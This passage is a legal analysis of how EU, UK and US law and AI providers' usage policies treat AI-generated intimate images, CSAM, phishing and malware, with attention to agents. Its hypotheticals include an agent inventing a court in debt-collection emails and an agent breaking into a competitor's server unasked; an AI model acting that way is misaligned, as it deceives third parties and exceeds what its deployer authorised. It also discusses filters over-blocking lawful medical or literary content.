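The employee could still have a claim under national laws on privacy, dignity and control over one's image, which the regulation leaves in place, and European data protection law may also apply. Once somebody notices the picture, asking the agent for another one like it would be use for a forbidden purpose. The AI Act's ban covers making and altering such material, not hosting it, but leaving the first picture online could break other laws.

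The case is more troubling if a shop learns that one picture in fifty comes out nude and carries on because the other forty-nine help it sell swimwear. The shop knows that nude pictures will result, but making them isn't its purpose. On its ordinary meaning, Article 5(1a) does not cover that shop. Criminal courts in some countries treat a nearly certain result as intended, but the article contains no such rule for regulators. The gap matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent can publish all fifty pictures before anyone looks at them.

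The rule has a sensible purpose, because most deployers cannot inspect or retrain a model, and a ban on accidents would make a small business liable for engineering it never saw. A narrower rule could have covered deployers who know about a recurring fault and do nothing, while still exempting real accidents.

### Is the standard too vague?

A provider cannot tell from the law exactly how effective its safeguards must be. If a service receives 100,000 requests for forbidden images in a month and its filter stops 99.9% of them, it still produces 100 images. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while recital 12 accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, and neither contains a figure. A recital helps courts interpret an EU law but cannot override an article, so a provider that relies on the weaker wording in recital 12 is taking a risk.

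The uncertainty could also lead companies to block lawful content. A company that fears a large fine may block all nudity, including medical illustrations and art, because blocking too much would hurt it less than missing an illegal image.

Recital 12 addresses part of this complaint by listing what the ban on intimate material does not cover, such as nude images that depict no identifiable person, realistic pictures that show only partial nudity and no intimate parts, and medical simulations with the patient's consent. Doctors can also use such systems for a patient who cannot consent, for instance in an emergency. In recital 14, the European Union defends the bans as justified limits on free expression and the freedom to conduct a business. It calls them "closely tailored", partly because providers of general systems need only take reasonable and adequate measures.

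These replies address the law's breadth better than its uncertainty. They help a provider decide which images to allow, but not work out how often the law allows its filter to fail. Pointing to the word "reasonable" to show that the law is proportionate also does little to help a provider that complains it cannot tell what the word means.

Still, a fixed maximum failure rate would have been worse. The measured rate depends heavily on which requests the testers choose, so a provider could pass by using an easy test. A small open-source project could also be unable to meet, or even measure, a rate that suits a large company's website. Legislators often use flexible standards for product safety and leave the detail to guidance and court decisions.

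The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the bans took effect. They explain how the bans apply and supplement its existing guidelines on the AI Act's other prohibitions. Anyone can comment until 8 January 2027, so providers will have to comply with the bans for at least five weeks with only a draft to guide them. The final version will not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has ultimate authority to interpret the article.

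### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The limit is the higher figure for most companies but the lower one for small and medium-sized firms (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €140,000.

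This makes sense for a small firm whose filter was not good enough, but the same limit protects a small firm that built a nudification app on purpose. Losing access to customers may threaten that firm more than the fine. The European Commission notes that people often find these apps through app stores. On 2 December it used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the apps from spreading.

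National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement of the AI Act bans. The AI Office generally has exclusive responsibility when the same company or corporate group developed both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. For example, it would supervise a laboratory's own chatbot, while a national authority would normally supervise an office agent that an unrelated firm built on the laboratory's model. The Commission also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines, and national authorities handle most other cases. Victims and organisations can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves.

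### The British gap

Britain's Online Safety Act generally excludes chatbots that neither search the web nor let their users share content. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport accepts that two chatbots posing similar risks can therefore be subject to different rules. The same agent might even move in and out of the Act's scope as its owner switches web search on and off.

Section 216A of the Online Safety Act gives ministers a new power to close this gap. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), written while the clause was still before Parliament, ministers may use the power to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content and the risk that people use AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences". These are crimes, including fraud, that the Act singles out for special attention.

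The second purpose matters more for agents. Much of the harm an agent can do comes from its actions, such as sending a thousand emails or moving money, and the text of each email may look harmless. A duty that covered only illegal content would miss some of that harm.

Regulations under section 216A can impose duties like those that already apply to social networks and search engines, including a duty to report child sexual exploitation. They can exempt some services or apply only above a threshold. They can also cover foreign companies if people in the UK can use the service and there are reasonable grounds to believe it poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

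The UK government said it took a broad power instead of writing the duties into the Act because it did not yet have enough evidence about which duties would work, and did not want to wait for another bill each time the technology changed. The drawback is that ministers can amend an Act of Parliament by regulation. Both Houses have to approve the regulations, but they normally cannot amend them.

Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the government is using the consultation that opened on 8 December to ask how, rather than whether, to close the gap. The government proposes a new category of AI services under Ofcom's supervision, and wants to address risks including fraud, terrorist content and sexual images. Because the consultation includes tools that act for a user, agents could be among the first services in the new category, though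 the rules they would have to follow do not exist yet.

In March 2026 the House of Lords approved amendments that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) expected the government to oppose them because it preferred to regulate chatbots through the Online Safety Act. Lawyers' summaries of the final Crime and Policing Act differ. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a new offence of this kind, while Osborne Clarke lists the Act's new offences without mentioning one and says the Act only lays the groundwork for regulating AI services.

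### Britain's offence for intimate-image tools

One British rule for AI tools, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, has been in force since 29 June 2026. It criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". Such an image is, broadly, a fake that looks like a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

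Unlike the offence for CSA image-generators, the section 99 offence does not cover possessing a generator of intimate images, and its test is explicitly objective. Someone supplies a thing for making such images if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think so. A developer could therefore be convicted if an app's name, advertising and functions all pointed to fake nudes, even if the developer privately hoped that customers would use it for something else.

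The definition covers tools for making fake intimate images of anyone, including people who consent, so consent matters only at the defence stage. A defendant then has to prove that they "took all reasonable steps" to prevent use without the depicted person's consent. A company that makes such a tool for adult performers would therefore need to show how it checks that the customer is the person depicted or has that person's consent.

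The British law is stricter than the EU test because a defendant relying on the defence must prove that they took every reasonable step. It is also narrower, because a general image model that some people misuse is probably not a thing "for use as" a generator of intimate images, so the offence may not cover it. The EU's second test was written for that kind of system.

The offence could cover an agent if its provider built in a function for making purported intimate images, even if another company's model generates them, because the British definition of a generator includes things that facilitate their creation. It is much less likely to cover an office agent that can call a general image service. Websites that unknowingly store a user's generator have the same protection as under the CSA offence. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police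 non-statutory guidance on the offence, but the courts will decide when a general tool becomes a generator.

### American law on publication and removal

The United States has no general federal duty to stop an AI system from generating illegal content. Its main federal law on fake intimate images is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person online without their consent. It covers both real images and "digital forgeries", which include AI images that a reasonable person could not tell apart from real ones.

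For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended to cause harm or caused it. The image must not be a matter of public concern or show something the person voluntarily exposed in public or commercially. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. The Act also punishes certain threats to publish.

The offence is publishing the image, so a man who generates a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it to himself does not commit it. Nor does the Act require the image generator's provider to refuse his request. If an agent makes the picture and posts it on his instructions, he has probably published it knowingly. If the agent posts it by mistake, prosecutors would have trouble finding anyone who knowingly published it.

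Since 19 May 2026, the Act's second part has required platforms to give people a way to report intimate images published without their consent. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. Osborne Clarke notes that Britain's Crime and Policing Act also adds a 48-hour deadline to the Online Safety Act.

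The American duty mainly covers services that primarily provide a forum for users' content, such as social networks. Email services are exempt. A standalone image generator that shows each picture only to the person who requested it fits the definition poorly. A victim can therefore get a picture removed from a social network, but this Act does not stop the service that made it from making another. The new picture would not be an identical copy, so the victim would have to find and report it separately.

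### State duties

Some states have gone further. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or distribute an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes. That covers a dedicated nudification service, but a general image model with poor filters would fall outside the ban because it has other purposes.

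California's law on companion chatbots took effect on the same day. It covers chatbots that offer human-like social relationships and excludes many ordinary business tools, so most office agents fall outside it. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. It must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, whatever the user's age.

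A separate Californian law covers businesses that support deepfake pornography services. A company that provides a service needed to run such a site can become liable if it does not stop within 30 days of receiving evidence about the site. This gives payment processors and web hosts a reason to act even if they never handle the images themselves.

### Does Section 230 protect generated output?

If victims sue an AI provider in the United States, the provider may invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 as a defence. This section bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider", so someone who posts a defamatory comment can be liable for it while the website that hosts it usually is not. The law defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part",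 for creating or developing the information.

The case against protecting AI output follows from that definition. When a chatbot generates a paragraph that no person wrote, its provider seems at least partly responsible for creating it. Justice Gorsuch suggested as much during the Supreme Court's 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, when he said that AI can generate content that goes beyond selecting or organising what others have written. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the law's two main authors, have also said that it was not meant to protect generative AI.

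Defenders of immunity reply that a model produces nothing until a user asks, and that it learned what to produce from other people's writing and pictures. Courts have protected search engines that display short extracts from websites and suggest ways to complete a search. On this view, a chatbot that summarises a false newspaper story is more like a search engine than like the newspaper.

Courts often ask whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit used this approach and denied a housing website immunity for questions that required users to state their sex and sexual orientation, but granted it immunity for comments that users wrote freely. This distinction is more useful for AI than a single rule for everything a model produces.

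The provider of a nudification service would have difficulty attributing the unlawful part of an image to somebody else, because the user supplies an ordinary photograph and the system adds the nudity that makes the result unlawful. A chatbot that repeats a user's own false sentence word for word has a much better claim to immunity.

An agent can both write and send content in one job. If a user writes a fraudulent email and the agent only sends it, the content came from the user. The agent's provider has contributed much more if the user asks for "something convincing" and the agent writes the email. A court may need the agent's records to find out whether the user or the agent wrote the sentence that deceived the victim.

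The Supreme Court has not decided whether Section 230 covers generated output. A ruling would not affect federal prosecutions, because the section has no effect on federal criminal law. It could decide many private lawsuits, and it could also weaken the state duties, since Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws. If the Court rejected immunity, a victim would still have to show that the provider broke some other law.

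## When does an email or a program become unlawful phishing or malware?

An email or a program usually becomes unlawful because of what somebody intends to do with it or the harm it does. Legislators have banned certain images of children outright, but they have not banned particular words or lines of code that way. The same fake login page can therefore be a training exercise or part of a fraud. Countries differ most on how early the crime begins. In England, making the page can be an offence before anybody has seen it, while American federal prosecutors generally have to show that someone used it or tried to.

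Suppose a freight company asks an AI agent to copy the company's staff login page and email its 400 employees a link to the copy. The security team records who types in a password and sends those people on a short course. Later, a stranger gets another agent to build the same page and sends it to the same employees, so that he can use their passwords to redirect the company's payments to his own account.

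### Phishing

American prosecutors can charge phishing as wire fraud. The U.S. Code's *Fraud by wire, radio, or television* (2023) applies to anyone who devises a scheme to defraud and sends a message across state or national borders to carry it out. The maximum sentence is normally 20 years.

The Ninth Circuit's *Wire Fraud (18 U.S.C. § 1343)*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, requires proof that the defendant intended to "deceive and cheat". Before a 2020 ruling, the instruction said "deceive or cheat". Under the current wording, the freight company does not commit wire fraud, because it deceives its employees but doesn't try to take money or property from them. The stranger intends to do both. He can be guilty even if every employee ignores his email, because prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone believed the lie or lost anything.

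Wire fraud requires a scheme aimed at money or property, so it is a poor fit for someone who steals a password only to read an ex-partner's messages. It also requires a transmission, so making a fake page is not enough. But a person who orders the page from an online agent sends that order over the internet. Prosecutors could argue that the order was itself an essential part of the scheme, or they could charge an attempt.

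California's *Anti-Phishing Act of 2005* makes it unlawful to seek identifying information online by posing as a business without that business's approval. The act does not mention an intent to defraud. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *California Anti-Phishing Law*, called it "relatively targeted and unobjectionable" compared with other state laws on online behaviour.

The freight company complies because it approved the imitation of its own page. If it had copied the login page of the outside firm that runs its email, it would have needed that firm's approval, even though it only wanted to protect its staff. A website or trademark owner harmed by an imitation can sue for its actual losses or $500,000, whichever is greater. The state can also seek up to $2,500 per violation (Micheli, 2022, *California Anti-Phishing Act*). A page that nobody has put online probably does not breach the act,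 because nobody has used it to ask for information.

The law in England, Wales and Northern Ireland applies earlier. Under the *Fraud Act 2006*, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to gain money or property or to cause someone a loss. Sections 6 and 7 cover "articles" for use in fraud, which include any program or electronic data, such as a saved web page or a draft email.

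Section 7 covers anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers to supply an article, either knowing that it is designed or adapted for use in fraud or intending someone to use it for fraud. The maximum sentence is ten years, the same as for fraud.

Section 6 makes it an offence to possess or control an article for use in fraud, with a maximum sentence of five years. Its wording includes no intention requirement, but NHS Shropshire, Telford and Wrekin's *Summary Of The Fraud Act* explains that prosecutors must prove the defendant had the article for that purpose. A general intention to commit fraud is enough, and Solicitors Journal notes that someone other than the defendant can be the one who plans to use the article.

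The stranger could argue that the agent made the page, not him. That might complicate a charge under section 7, but section 6 applies once he has the file, whoever made it. The freight company breaks neither section with its identical file because nobody intends to use it for fraud.

Similarly, *Directive (EU) 2019/713* (2019) requires EU member states to criminalise making or distributing tools primarily designed for payment fraud.

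### Malware

With malware, the main question is usually whether the computer's owner gave permission. A person violates the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030) by knowingly causing the transmission of a program, code or command and, as a result, intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. "Damage" includes making data unavailable, so ransomware that locks files counts even if the owner later recovers them.

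The Act also punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The stranger commits this offence when he logs in with an employee's password and looks at the payment records. If he also damages the system, he can be guilty of a further offence even if he didn't intend the damage.

The Act does not list writing malware as an offence. In the U.S. Senate's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2003), the State Department explained that American law did not directly criminalise possessing or distributing tools for damaging data or disrupting systems. But the Act punishes attempts and conspiracies, so a programmer who agrees to write ransomware for a gang can be guilty before the gang uses it. Trafficking in stolen passwords with intent to defraud is also a crime.

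UK Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function in order to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. Other sections cover damage and disruption. Section 3A, set out in UK Parliament's *Computer misuse offences*, again covers the tool itself, including programs and data that people might use for these crimes.

It is a crime to make or adapt such a tool intending it to be used for a computer-misuse offence, to supply one believing that such use is likely, or to obtain one in order to commit an offence with it. The maximum sentence is two years.

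The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty, requires countries to pass laws of this kind. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) reprints the treaty with its official explanations. Article 6 covers producing, selling, distributing or possessing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime, if the person acts without right and intends someone to use it for such a crime.

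The drafters chose the word "primarily" as a compromise. They considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could almost never prove that a tool met this test. They also rejected a rule that covered every tool and depended entirely on the owner's intent. They expected their wording to exclude most dual-use tools, and they added a paragraph stating that Article 6 does not impose liability for "the authorised testing or protection of a computer system".

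Countries can opt out of much of Article 6. The United States did so for tools that damage data or disrupt systems, as the reservation reproduced by WIPO shows.

Article 7 of the European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU* (2013) closely follows the treaty but does not require countries to criminalise possession alone. The directive's preamble acknowledges that a program "particularly suitable" for an attack may have a legitimate purpose. It also excludes from criminal liability people who lack criminal intent, such as a tester hired by a company or someone who does not know that access was unauthorised.

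### Code that tests a vulnerability

Suppose a bank hires a security tester, who asks an agent for a program that checks whether a known flaw lets outsiders read customer files. If the tester runs it on the bank's server with the bank's permission, the tester commits no offence under any of these laws.

If the tester runs the same program on another bank's server without permission and reads a file, the tester commits a crime in both the United States and Britain. In Britain, running the program can be a crime even if it fails to get in, because the basic offence requires only an attempt to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised.

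Some researchers test systems without permission so they can report flaws. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's May 2022 charging policy, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, federal prosecutors should decline cases against good-faith security research. The researcher must be testing or fixing a flaw, trying to avoid harming anyone, and using the results mainly to improve security. The policy gives researchers no legal rights, and the computer's owner may still be able to sue.

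Suppose the tester publishes the program so that other banks can check their own servers. Criminals can download it too. The Budapest Convention and the EU directive do not require countries to punish the tester, who neither designed the program for crime nor intends anyone to use it that way. American law does not directly ban distributing it.

British law gives security testers less protection. Section 3A has no express exception for security work, so a tester who supplies a program believing that somebody is likely to use it to attack a bank may commit an offence. The section does not specify how likely the misuse has to be, or whether one criminal among thousands of honest users is enough.

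| Law | Act | Knowledge or intent | Is making a tool an offence before anyone uses it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wire fraud | Sending a message, or causing one to be sent, to carry out a fraud | Intent to deceive and cheat | No, unless it amounts to an attempt or conspiracy |
| California Anti-Phishing Act | Seeking identifying information while posing as a business without its approval | None stated | Probably not |
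| UK Fraud Act, sections 6 and 7 | Possessing, making or supplying an article for fraud | Intent that someone use it for fraud; for making or supplying, knowing its design is enough | Yes |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Unauthorised access, or damage caused by sending code | Varies; usually intentional access or intentional damage | No, unless it amounts to an attempt or conspiracy |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Making, supplying or obtaining a tool | Intent; for supplying, believing that misuse is likely is enough | Yes |
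| EU Directive 2013/40, Article 7 | Making, obtaining or distributing a program designed primarily for computer crime | Intent that someone use it for such a crime | Yes, under national law |
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | The same acts, plus possession | Intent that someone use it for such a crime | Yes, under national law, unless the country has opted out |

### Liability when an agent does the work

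A user who orders a crime cannot avoid liability just because the agent sent the message. The wire fraud statute covers anyone who "causes" a transmission, and under the Ninth Circuit instruction a person does so if they can reasonably foresee the transmission. The American and British computer crime laws also refer to causing a transmission or causing a computer to act.

A vague order is harder to judge. Suppose a debt collector tells an AI agent to get 200 people to pay, and the agent decides to send them emails from an invented court. The collector wanted the money but did not plan the lie, so American prosecutors would struggle to prove that the collector intended to deceive anyone. Their case would be much stronger if the collector read complaints about the emails and then ordered another batch.

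The Fraud Act makes it riskier not to check what the agent says, because a representation is false under the Act if it is untrue or misleading and the person making it knows that it "might be". A debt collector who suspected that the agent was lying could therefore meet that part of the test. Prosecutors would still have to prove dishonesty, and the defence could argue that the agent's statement was not the debt collector's.

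These statutes do not specify who counts as making a false statement when software generates one that no person wrote. The Ninth Circuit revised its instruction in March 2026, and the commentary on it discusses mortgage lenders and investment advisers but cites no case involving a software-generated falsehood.

A company may deploy an agent and leave it running without ever asking for anything unlawful. Under the EU directive, countries must be able to hold a company liable if poor supervision allowed "a person under its authority" to commit a computer crime for the company's benefit. That could cover a freight company whose employee uses an agent to break into a competitor's server. If the agent breaks in while carrying out a harmless order to research competitors' prices, no person has intentionally committed the crime, and the rule does not seem to apply.

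A prosecutor might argue that an agent is a tool, so whoever runs it is responsible for what it does. That establishes who caused the break-in, but most of these offences also require knowledge or intent, so carelessness is not enough. The prosecutor's argument is stronger if the deployer has been warned. A company that knows its agent is breaking into servers and leaves it running because the information is useful will struggle to deny that it intended the next break-in.

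California's act could be riskier for a careless deployer because it does not mention intent. If a company's agent poses as a bank and asks people for their account details, the bank could sue the company without proving that anyone there planned the impersonation. The company could reply that the act covers a person who represents "itself" to be a business, and that the company never did so. The wording leaves it unclear whether an agent's impersonation counts as its deployer's.

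The provider of a general-purpose agent has good defences under most of these laws, because it does not intend its customers to commit fraud and did not design its model primarily for crime. The owner of a service built to write phishing pages has no such defence, and section 7 of the Fraud Act would clearly apply.

Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act is the hardest provision for an ordinary provider, because it covers supplying a program while believing that criminal use is likely. AI companies know that criminals misuse their models, and some publish reports about it. A literal reading might therefore cover any company that supplies a capable coding model. It would also cover companies that sell operating systems and ordinary programming tools, so a court would have good reason to require a belief about a particular program or customer.

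A provider could form that narrower belief if its staff learn that a customer is building ransomware and let the customer continue. If a classifier flags the customer but no employee reads the alert, prosecutors would have to argue that a company can believe something that only its software has detected. Section 3A does not address this. It may also discourage providers from looking for misuse, because a provider that never looks may be in a safer position than one that looks and responds slowly.

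In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims sue the person who violated it, but it bars claims under the Act for negligently designed software. A business whose files an agent destroyed would therefore have to show that the agent's provider itself violated the Act, or sue under another law.

### Duties to filter

None of these fraud and computer-misuse laws requires a provider to filter for phishing or malware. They punish people and companies for what they do. The EU's bans of December 2026 do require safeguards, but they cover only sexual material. The closest EU duty is in Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act's preamble mentions offensive cyber capabilities as an example. A provider might use filters to meet that duty, but the article does not require it to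 block every phishing email or malicious program.

In Britain, the Online Safety Act requires social networks and search engines to deal with fraudulent content, but it exempts email services and does not cover many AI agents. Ministers could use their new power over AI services to extend its fraud duties to those agents. Until they do, a provider that blocks a request for a fake login page is usually enforcing its own usage policy.

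## How do platform terms turn these laws into rules for agents?

AI providers turn these laws into rules by banning things they can observe, such as a copy of a bank's login page, where legal liability would depend on what the customer intended. Their usage policies are much shorter than the statutes and often stricter. Anthropic, for instance, bans sexual stories about fictional children, although such stories are not CSAM under American, British or EU law. It also holds customers responsible for whatever their agents do, even where criminal law might hold nobody responsible.

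### Four current policies

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November, and OpenAI introduced a new version of its policy on 20 November. SpaceXSI (2026), formerly xAI, makes Grok and has had its current policy since 14 August. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the oldest of the four and last changed on 17 December 2024. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is by far the longest, partly because it gives examples under every heading.

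| Provider and date | Child safety | Phishing and fraud | Malware and hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 12 November 2026 | Bans CSAM, grooming and sexualising minors, "including in fictional settings or via roleplay with the model" | Bans content for phishing, scams and social engineering, including websites that mimic legitimate ones | Bans malicious code and lists other kinds of intrusion; permits authorised security work |
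| OpenAI, 20 November 2026 | Bans CSAM "whether or not any portion is AI generated", grooming, sextortion and sexualising children | Bans "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" | Bans compromising another's system, including "malicious or abusive cyber activity" |
| Google, 17 December 2024 | Bans content that "relates to child sexual abuse or exploitation" | Bans content that facilitates phishing, as well as frauds and scams | Bans content that facilitates malware or disrupts others' services |
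| SpaceXSI, 14 August 2026 | Bans "sexualizing or exploiting children" | Bans phishing, defrauding, scamming and deceptive impersonation | Bans hacking, and introducing malware into its own service |

The platforms' terms differ more in wording than in what they cover. OpenAI's policy doesn't name phishing or malware, but its ban on fraud covers a fake login page that steals passwords, and its ban on abusive cyber activity covers ransomware. SpaceXSI's terms mention malware only where they forbid attacks on its own service. If a customer used Grok to write ransomware for use elsewhere, the company would have to rely on its ban on hacking or its general rule against illegal activity.

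Google's clause on child abuse is the broadest of the four if read literally, because a newspaper article about a trial and a leaflet for survivors both "relate to" child sexual abuse. Google's general exception for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work could cover both, but Google says only that it "may" make exceptions, so nobody is entitled to one.

SpaceXSI's policy also reflects the Grok scandal of early 2026. An earlier version, from when the company was still xAI, banned depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner". The current version also explicitly bans undressing or "nudifying" real people.

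### From fraud law to a rule about web pages

Comparing Anthropic's policy with fraud law shows how a prohibition on phishing can become a rule that staff and software can apply, although Anthropic does not explain in the policy how it drafted its rules.

1. The law turns on intent. Wire fraud, for example, requires an intent to deceive and cheat. A provider sees the request and the output. It cannot question the customer, and it may have only seconds to respond.
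2. Anthropic replaces intent with conduct. Its ban on phishing content includes "websites or domains that mimic legitimate webpages". A reviewer can compare two pages without knowing who ordered the copy or why.
3. Examples show what the rule means for agents. In its agent guidance, Anthropic adds impersonating people without their consent to its bans on look-alike websites and phishing content. It also lists what a thief might do next, such as using someone's stored credentials to get into their account.
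4. The policy names the people it binds. It covers everyone who sends input to Anthropic's products, including those who reach Claude through a cloud company or another firm's app.
5. Anthropic attaches a sanction. It may warn customers, limit their use, or suspend or close their accounts. It needs only to suspect a violation, whereas a prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

The stranger who copied the freight company's login page to steal passwords breaks this rule as soon as the agent builds the page. Anthropic can act at that point, while American prosecutors might have to wait until he sends an email.

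The freight company's security team, which asked for an identical page to train its own staff, has a weaker case under the terms than in law. Anthropic permits authorised security testing, but the sentence permitting it begins "This section" and appears in the section on computer systems. The ban on phishing content is in a separate section on fraud, which has no such exception.

The company still has a good argument, because the policy gives look-alike websites as an example of phishing, and a page built for staff training defrauds no one. The agent guidance weakens this argument because it lists creating such websites as a violation in itself. But Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), which introduced the guidance, says it supplements the policy and does not replace or override it.

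A literal ban on mimicking legitimate web pages would also cover a shop that asks an agent for a test copy of its own website before a redesign. A provider is unlikely to close the shop's account over that, but the example shows why providers' rules must still consider purpose. Words such as "fraudulent" and "malicious" describe what someone is trying to do, and Google bans impersonating a person without disclosure only when the customer does it "in order to deceive".

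### The same steps for CSAM

CSAM laws depend less on intent, but they depend on other things a provider cannot easily determine, such as whether the child in an image is real or whether a jury would find the image obscene. Which of these matter varies by country.

Anthropic avoids most of these questions by banning the sexualisation of minors in any form. It defines a minor as anyone under 18, "regardless of jurisdiction". The policy's examples of prohibited content include writing meant to impersonate a child, which a groomer could use, and instructions for concealing abuse. The rule applies to the same people as the phishing rule, but breaking it can lead to more than losing an account, because Anthropic also reports CSAM to the authorities.

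The rule's coverage of text matters particularly for Claude, because Anthropic states in its developer guidance that Claude does not produce photorealistic images or video. A rule limited to images, as the legal definitions are, would miss most of the sexual material about children that Claude could write. The policy also bans facilitating the creation of CSAM, which covers an agent built on Claude that sends a description to another company's image generator by tool call.

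OpenAI also bans "sexualizing children" without limiting the ban to images. Its policy separately forbids "underaged sexual or violent roleplay" in a list about teenagers' use of its products. "Underaged" could describe the user or the character, but the general ban probably covers sexualising a character under 18 either way.

None of the four policies defines "sexualise", so some cases are hard to judge. A novelist might ask an agent to edit a chapter in which a woman remembers being abused at 12. A school nurse might want a plain explanation of contraception for 15-year-olds. Neither request necessarily sexualises a child, but a cautious reviewer or a crude filter could treat both as violations.

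### Rules stricter than the law

The terms also restrict impersonation more than the law does. Anthropic's agent guidance bans impersonating any individual, "private or public", without consent. An agent that writes to a man's sister in his name as a practical joke, without his consent, would break the rule even though nobody is trying to get money or personal information.

The main policy's rule on impersonation exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction, but the agent guidance does not repeat that exemption. A comedian who has an agent run a clearly marked parody account would therefore have to rely on the main policy. OpenAI requires consent for using a person's likeness only where the result "could confuse authenticity", so an obvious cartoon of a politician would normally be acceptable.

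Providers' rules on sexual images of adults apply at an earlier stage than some laws do. Someone who makes a fake intimate image and keeps it private does not violate the American Take It Down Act, but would violate Anthropic's policy. The policy also bans making tools designed to produce such images.

Some of the extra restrictions have little to do with these laws. Anthropic bans sexually explicit content, including "erotic chats" between consenting adults, and Google bans content made for pornography or sexual gratification. OpenAI's policy forbids sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and exposing minors to sexual material, but does not generally ban erotica for adults. All three companies operate under much the same laws, so these differences reflect their own product choices.

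### Exceptions for security work

Providers have more reason to make exceptions for hacking than for CSAM, because companies routinely pay people to attack their systems. Anthropic permits security research, testing and tool development in any of these situations:

- the customer owns or operates the system;
- the system's owner has authorised the work;
- the work falls within an authorised bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, or a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells them how to report flaws.

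In every case the work must also comply with the law. Even when the contract permits a tester to write an attack tool, it cannot protect a British tester from prosecution under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act.

The bank's security tester from the earlier example can therefore ask Claude for a program that checks the bank's server. Publishing the program for other banks is less clearly allowed, because one bank's permission covers only its own systems. Much would depend on what the program does. The policy forbids automated tools "designed to compromise multiple systems at scale without authorization", and a program that only reports whether a server has the flaw does not fit that description well.

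Anthropic runs real-time safeguards that can block work its policy allows. Under the policy, a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for access with adjusted safeguards. Anthropic has a similar programme for the life sciences, but its policy mentions none for child safety.

### How Anthropic's rules grew

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) had a single line on phishing and malware, which banned using Claude to "generate content for fraudulent activities, scams, phishing, or malware". Another line covered unauthorised access to computers. Both lines suited a chatbot, which could write a deceptive email but needed a person to send it.

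Anthropic renamed the document the following year. It also merged separate lists of rules for businesses and for everyone else into "Universal Usage Standards", to make clear that some rules apply to all customers (*Updating our Usage Policy*, 2024). The *Usage Policy* (2024) replaced a short paragraph on child abuse with six specific prohibitions, including one on grooming. But the line on phishing and malware barely changed, except that it now applied to content "that can result in direct financial or psychological harm".

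The larger change for agents came in August 2025, when Anthropic announced a new section on compromising computers and networks, effective 15 September, and published the separate agent guidance. Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns* gave the section's title as "Do Not Compromise Computer or Network Systems". Anthropic had already released Claude Code, a programming agent, and Computer Use, which lets Claude operate a computer. It warned that such tools created risks of "scaled abuse, malware creation, and cyber attacks".

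The current title adds "Without Authorization". The section now contains eight prohibitions, including finding or exploiting flaws without the owner's permission, bypassing security controls, and building tools for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic until it stops working. Most cover actions an agent might take, whereas the 2023 line on malware covered something a chatbot might write.

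According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify existing rules. The company added examples because Claude had taken on "longer, more independent work" over the previous year. It also drew on misuse it had observed, including networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites run with Claude.

The child-safety rules became broader in one way. The 2024 policy banned fetishising minors, while the current text also bans sexualising them and mentions fiction and role-play. *Children's Safety Protections*, by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, describes the wording as "closing creative framing loopholes", meaning that a user cannot get around the ban by calling the material a story.

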